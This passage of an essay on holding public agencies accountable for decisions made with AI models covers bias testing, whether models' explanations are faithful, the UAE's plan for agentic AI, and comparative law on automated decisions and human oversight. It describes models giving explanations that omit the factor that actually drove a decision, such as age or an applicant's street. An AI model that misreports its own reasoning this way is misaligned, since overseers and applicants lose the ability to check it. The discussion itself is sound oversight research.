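A reviewer who still has the same version of a model can rerun a file with one detail changed, but she can't do this with a caseworker, who remembers the original file.

A reviewer can also test a model on far more cases than any official could decide. Suppose she invents 2,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they have children. If the model should choose each equally often but picks the one with children 53% of the time, chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample that large. A caseworker who completes 17 files a week would need about four and a half years to decide the same 4,000 files. The test can only find leanings that the reviewer thought to look for.

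Finally, a computer can log every instruction, input and answer. A log of the model's stated reasons is less reliable, because they may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the reasoning behind the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one test. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and judges this generous. The researcher then adds that Jordan did it "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes, and leave it out otherwise.

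A manager could run the same test with an applicant's age. If changing the age reversed 20 decisions and the explanations mentioned age in only 5 of them, the log would omit the real reason for the other 15.

Evidence on faithfulness is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that seeing a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. But an explanation can help in this way and still omit an important factor, for example by correctly mentioning rent arrears but not the applicant's nationality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. Their conclusions vary between tasks and models. An agency therefore needs to test explanations on its own files before relying on them.

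Officials can also invent their written reasons after making a decision. A tribunal can question an official and compare her with colleagues, but it can't rerun her decision as it can a model's, so in this respect a model is easier to check.

### The Emirati plan

The United Arab Emirates is trying some of these substitutes on a large scale. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions, in his words, "without human intervention". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* says that the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the systems. The office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* describes models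 that make decisions independently.

The plan therefore still uses careers as a restraint, but it rewards ministers for speed. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They fear that one mistake could affect thousands of people before anyone notices, and that someone who appeals might go from one automated system to another without reaching a person. Their evidence comes from the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, where the systems were older and were not AI agents of this kind.

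The government has since described several safeguards. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, says every federal AI agent must connect to a central system that logs each action and "every specific thought". People and AI systems audit the logs. If an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. The government currently considers about 30% of services too risky for AI. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) describes a design guide under which exceptional cases go to an employee and people can object.

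These measures address hearings, logs and institutional responsibility. But a log of an agent's "thoughts" is useful only to the extent that they reflect how it actually reached its decision, and an AI auditor may share the mistakes of the agent it checks. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that the government's shared platform gives agencies access to both commercial and openly available models. Agencies could therefore reduce the risk of shared mistakes by choosing models that err differently.

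Most of the services described so far involve little discretion. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, mentions licence renewals, fine payments and electricity connections. Dubai's electricity and water authority converted 16 of its 21 services in under 90 days. The government has also announced an assistant for tax auditing, which would have allocative authority if it chose whom to audit.

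Al Olama calls any decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line". Ajman, one of the seven emirates, first used an AI agent to renew a trade licence in July. Renewing a licence threatens nobody's livelihood, but refusing to renew one can close a shop. Agents could avoid crossing that line if they could only approve renewals and passed every possible refusal to an official.

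## Whether the law can make someone answer for the decision

Under the Emirati rules, the institution that deploys an AI agent is responsible if the agent harms someone. Similarly, when software advises a British official, the public authority remains legally responsible for the decision (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires someone who can question the authority and judge its answers. American courts ask whether the legislature supplied criteria. Germany reserves many discretionary decisions for people, while Britain lets software decide and gives the person affected certain rights.

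### Requiring criteria

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged a law that let the president adjust customs duties to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has very rarely found such a principle missing. One exception is the 1935 *Schechter* case, which Lowi wanted to revive.

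The most recent test came in the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum and told the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount. In early 2022, this came to 25.2% of the companies' relevant revenue. The Court held, six to three, that Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the commission's power. It read "sufficient" as a ceiling as well as a floor, because the law also describes whom the fund should help and which services it may pay for.

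The challengers wanted a numerical limit. The Court answered that a law with such a limit can still leave an agency with boundless power, and that a law can constrain an agency tightly without one. For example, a rule that the city must pay exactly 20 grants of a fixed amount from the hardship fund would determine the total spending but not who gets the money.

Another part of the test is whether courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. The Harvard Law Review's *Article I Leading Case* adds that how much discretion the Court allows depends on the scope of the power.

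The test applies only to Congress's instructions to an agency. If it were applied to an agency's instructions to a model, most of it would be easy to meet. "Choose the 20 residents in greatest need from those with incomes below a set line" states a policy and some boundaries, and American courts have accepted less from Congress. Fox's question to ChatGPT, whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, would do worse because it put no limit on what counted. The requirement that outsiders can check compliance is harder to meet. Outsiders could confirm that the 20 people chosen live in the city and have low incomes, but not that they were the neediest, so an instruction can pass most of the test and still permit billions of different lists.

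The Court's second ruling in the same case may matter more for software. A private company runs the fund and calculates the figures the commission uses to set the companies' payments. The challengers said that the commission had given its power away to that company. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for their competitors, but in 1940 it accepted a law that let producers make proposals for an agency to approve, change or reject. The fund company's role was closer to that of the 1940 producers, because the commission appoints its board, can revise its projections, and can change the rate for 14 days after publishing it.

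By the same reasoning, a vendor's model could rank applicants as long as the agency controlled it and could change the list. But an agency that approved every list without reading it would have the same formal authority over the model as one that studied each name.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) draws on this body of law to suggest when people should let AI systems help govern AI. In one of Caputo's examples, a model could research and propose the level of risk at which a company must evaluate a system thoroughly, if it had clear guidance and followed a set process. An accountable person might then accept or reject the proposal. Caputo would also require the model to give reasons and respond to public comments, and would reserve some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for people or for systems under close human instruction.

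Caputo describes the comparison between agencies and models as preliminary. It works best for a problem they share: both may have information their overseers lack and act as if they had different goals. It works less well for sanctions, because Congress can summon the head of an agency that ignores its guidance or cut the agency's budget, but it can't do either to a model. The sanction therefore has to fall on whoever chose to rely on the model.

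### Reserving discretion for people

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, prohibits fully automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. This seems to directly address the problem of weak criteria.

However, German law does not always treat a weak criterion as leaving discretion. German courts treat most undefined legal terms as having one right answer, which they can review in full. If a court took that view of "in need", section 35a would not prevent automation, provided a statute authorised it, even though reasonable reviewers would disagree about who qualified. Whether the bar applies depends on how lawyers classify a phrase, which may not reflect how many outcomes the phrase allows in practice.

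Social benefits have their own procedural code. Its section 31a allows software to issue a decision whenever nothing about the case calls for an official, and it doesn't mention discretion, so a German hardship fund might fall under this more permissive rule. Both codes at least require the authority to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the program would not have picked up. That would help the woman who fled a violent husband if she knew to mention that she had fled.

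The larger gap is that section 35a covers only full automation. If a caseworker opens the model's list and clicks "approve", a person has issued the decision. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares the law of several countries and argues that much discretion is now exercised in designing the system, before any case arrives. She thinks the old division between bound and discretionary decisions is no longer adequate and proposes distinguishing between human, automated and hybrid decisions.

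European data protection law offers a way to deal with hybrid decisions. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrets, and said that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, even though only SCHUFA could do so.

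The same regulation binds public authorities, so the reasoning probably extends to an agency whose staff rely heavily on a model's ranking. The Court set no figure for "strongly". If caseworkers follow 980 of 1,000 recommendations, they may be deferring to the model, or the model may usually be right. An agency could test this by inserting 50 recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the caseworkers reject.

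The EU's AI Act would add duties on testing, logging and human oversight for systems that decide who may receive essential public benefits. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

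Some national courts have moved faster. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Ferrari Zumbini reports that French law has treated the code of administrative algorithms as a public document since 2016. Access to the code is valuable when the rules are written in it, because a programmer can find the line that led to a refusal. A programmer would learn very little about a refusal from the code that runs a language model. An applicant would need the exact instruction given to the model, the name of the model version, and a chance to run it again.

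### Allowing automation with safeguards

The UK no longer has a general ban on fully automated decisions about people. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of its data protection regulation has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The authority must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data, so a hardship fund that considered illness would need a further legal basis to leave the decision to software.

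Huq points out that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the model strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose the city's model ranks Ana 21st and she gets no grant. She has all four rights under Article 22C if no official took part, but none of them if a caseworker examined the list for long enough to count as meaningfully involved. She may still have other rights of appeal in that case, but she may not know whether a caseworker was involved.

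In the British asylum system, software can shape a decision without making it. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two tools used in asylum casework and finds no adequate assessment of how they affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate. It also finds inadequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering the process. An official who relies on such information still decides the claim, so Article 22C would probably not apply.

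### The duty to inquire

Huq proposes to fill this gap with an older rule of English law. In the 1970s Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils within a few months, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without their help.

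Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on a model's recommendation must inquire into the model as well as the applicant, and must have some basis for thinking the model is reliable and suits the task. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of the main inputs.

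This duty becomes more demanding as criteria become weaker. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. A city that asked a model for the people in "greatest need" would therefore need to find out more than one that used software to compare incomes with a fixed threshold. Given the experimental evidence, it might ask whether a second run gives the same names, whether the order of the files changes the result, and whether anyone has tested the current version.

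The duty is easy to meet, though. The authority decides how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq cites, doubts that this is enough when AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority depends on a model, information about the model's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. No court has to accept his extension of *Tameside*. An authority that loses can also commission a test and then refuse the same applicant again.

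Applicants would also need evidence, which may be hard to get. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, notes in *AI and Public Law* that judicial review ordinarily involves no oral evidence, cross-examination or order to disclose documents. The court relies instead on the authority's duty to explain all the relevant facts candidly, which may not work if the authority doesn't understand its own software. Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence, and perhaps cross-examination of experts, which would make cases slower and more expensive.

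The first question is whether the authority has the legal power to decide by machine at all. British courts let officials exercise many of a minister's powers without an express delegation, but it doesn't follow that software may exercise them too. If Parliament gave discretion to a particular person, full automation may be unlawful, and it may also breach the rule against fettering that discretion. Sales thinks an official can lawfully use a model's output if she exercises real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data.

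### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Section 35a, Article 22C and the American rule on private helpers all give weight to a person who can overrule the software. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies expected, and that the promise of it made it easier to adopt faulty systems and harder to hold anyone responsible. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

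Later experiments had more varied results. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not show this bias, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them alert to it.

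*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants worked in human resources and banking, but there is no obvious reason to expect staff in a benefits office to do better.

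A reviewer can also introduce errors by reversing correct decisions. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of those mistakes but reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions, so the total number of errors rises to 58. If the model had got 200 wrong and she had corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, she would have corrected 120, wrongly reversed 32, and cut the total to 112. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with gains when the people alone outperformed the AI and losses when the AI alone outperformed the people.

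These studies can count mistakes only by comparing decisions with a correct answer, or at least with an agreed idea of discrimination. When the criterion is "greatest need", a reviewer may have neither. She can notice that the model has misread a payslip, but because she sees files one at a time, she can't see a tendency to favour families that shows only across many of them.

### Reasons that a model wrote

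A duty to give reasons lets the person affected understand a decision, lets a court review it, and makes the decision-maker think. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, considers whether text from a model can satisfy this duty under German and EU law, using a building permit as an example. In the example, the model reads the application and drafts a complete decision, including an explanation, which an official then issues, changes or replaces.

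Pesch thinks the draft can't satisfy the duty if nobody is meaningfully involved. A model might refuse a permit because of the applicant's street and then write a correct paragraph about the distance to the neighbour's wall. That explanation would be legally sound, but it wouldn't be the reason for the refusal. But if an official checks the draft and agrees with it, Pesch thinks its reasons become her own, even if she changes nothing, and the model has only saved her time. A court can then assess those reasons as it would any others.

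Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, is less willing to accept borrowed reasons. He would allow them for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as those about fishing licences or red-light camera tickets. In other cases, he thinks a person should engage with the applicant's arguments and set out the answer.

His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The model would read the transcript and evidence and draft a ruling, which a referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which take roughly 36 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If the five minutes include the referee's review, she can check that the draft is coherent but not that it matches what the witnesses said. Mistakes of fact would then be hard to undo, because a Nevada court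 hearing a further appeal can't substitute its own view of the evidence for the referee's.

Australian courts have addressed a similar problem with human assistants. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister who had to consider representations about an Aboriginal heritage site relied on a summary of them. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written, and that a summary gave him only someone else's view of it. In *Carrascalao* (2017), another minister had more than 700 pages of material before him when he cancelled two visas. The court set the cancellations aside because he had spent at most 43 minutes on the two decisions together. Pasquale doesn't think a minister must read every page, but he expects the minister to consider the core arguments.

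Pesch and Pasquale disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject a referee who signs unread drafts, and Pesch's argument depends on the check being genuine. In practice, Pesch would let the official start from the draft, while the Australian cases suggest that on important points she has to go back to what the applicant said. That takes longer, but it gives her some chance of noticing an argument the draft left out.

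Either rule is difficult to enforce. Pasquale quotes the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping but worried about their cost and how to define the offence. Courts do resist reasons that officials invent after a decision. Sales says they should be as wary when an authority explains a model's decision after someone has challenged it, especially if the responsible official can't account for the result herself. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, asks whether source code and training data could count as reasons. For a language model, they would be a poor substitute for reasons, since an applicant who received all of them would still not know why she came 21st.

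### Australia after Robodebt

Requiring an official to have thought about a decision can also weaken review. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on his debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no officer had reached that conclusion through a mental process. If courts applied this reasoning to a refusal that no official had considered, the applicant might have no decision to challenge. Australian benefits law avoids this problem by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's head.

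The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation across government. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and independent experts could examine its rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle. By the end of 2024 it had replaced the tribunal that hears benefit appeals and consulted the public on the framework, but had not put the framework into law.

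Robodebt was already unlawful, so a general statute would probably have helped its victims mainly by requiring the department to publish its averaging rule, which any lawyer could then have compared with the law. Publishing the instruction "choose those in greatest need" would give a lawyer much less to compare.

According to Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A refused applicant can now use one to write a long appeal in minutes. This helps people who can't afford a lawyer, but a tribunal with the same number of members will have less time to question the agency in each case.

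### Making government easier to inspect

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement: AI and the Scrutable State* (Caputo, 2026) is the most hopeful account of how AI could improve accountability. Caputo calls a state scrutable when outsiders can understand why it acted and who was responsible. He thinks government has faced the same problem since the railways. It needs expertise to handle new technology, but expertise makes its decisions harder to oversee, and the usual remedy of more procedure makes them harder still. A recent American revision of one air pollution limit, for example, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

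Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has responded to complexity by moving power to institutions that people can identify more easily. In June 2026, for example, it ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo accepts that the complexity is real but thinks this remedy sacrifices expertise. He wants agencies to use AI to process claims and comments, and courts, Congress and the public to use it to search the record, find the assumptions that matter and test them.

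He proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an agency changed a model in a way that in effect amended the rule it applied, the agency would have to follow the same procedure as for changing the rule itself. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its system to a proper standard, rather than on its expertise.

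The rule on model changes addresses a problem that ordinary administrative law hardly covers. A later version of Claude Opus accepted far fewer research papers than an earlier one given the same instruction, so a lawyer looking for a new rule would have found none. Under Caputo's approach, the change in results would matter. But the approach would need a threshold, and an agency could stay below it by making a series of small updates that each moved approvals by a point or two.

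Deferring to audits is riskier when criteria are weak. If the agency chooses the audit's measure of need, it sets the standard on which the court will rely. An audit also describes the whole caseload, so a finding that the model is right 97% of the time does not help the three applicants in 100 whom it gets wrong unless each can still have her own file reviewed.

Caputo's most speculative hope, which he also expressed in his 2025 paper, is that researchers will eventually be able to verify a model's real reasons. That would give courts something they have never had from officials, but the mixed evidence on whether models' explanations are faithful doesn't yet support it. His dossier would be useful anyway, because an applicant's lawyer could learn from it which version and instruction to ask about.

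### Who could be questioned

Suppose a public hardship fund with no special rules of its own refuses Ana a grant after a language model ranks her 21st. Her legal position depends on where she lives and how much an official took part in the decision.

| Law | Who must answer | Who can ask | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The agency | A court | Whether it had authority and gave a satisfactory explanation |
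| German administrative law | The authority | An administrative court | Whether the law allowed automation, and whether the authority used any discretion properly |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | The authority, and possibly whoever supplied a decisive score | Ana, a data protection regulator or a court | How the system reached its result |
| UK Article 22C, no meaningful human involvement | The authority | Ana, the data protection regulator or a court | The decision itself, with a person to reconsider it |
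| UK *Tameside* duty, official involved | The authority | A court | What it knew about the model, if courts accept Huq's argument |
| Australian federal benefits law | The department | A tribunal, then a court on points of law | Whether Ana should have received the grant |

The Australian tribunal has an advantage when criteria are weak, because it can decide the case again. The other courts mostly need to find a legal fault, and a decision made under "greatest need" may not contain one. The tribunal can give Ana the grant without first finding that the department was wrong. But it would be exercising the same loose discretion, one applicant at a time, and nobody appearing before it would have to explain why pensioners keep losing to families.

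That pattern is a matter for an auditor, a regulator or a legislative committee, which can demand figures for the whole caseload and question the manager who wrote the instruction. Ana's own case would probably never reach that manager. Apart from the SCHUFA ruling, which could apply to a supplier whose score effectively settles the result, these laws direct questions to the public authority rather than to the company that trained the model. The city would have to get the answers from the company, and it can do so only if its contract gives it that right.

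The rules of evidence may matter as much as the choice of court. In the humanities case, lawyers could question Fox and Cavanaugh, the two men who chose the grants, under oath, and the judge could order a second search for documents. In an ordinary British judicial review, the court would probably have received a written statement from the agency, and the two men might never have been questioned.
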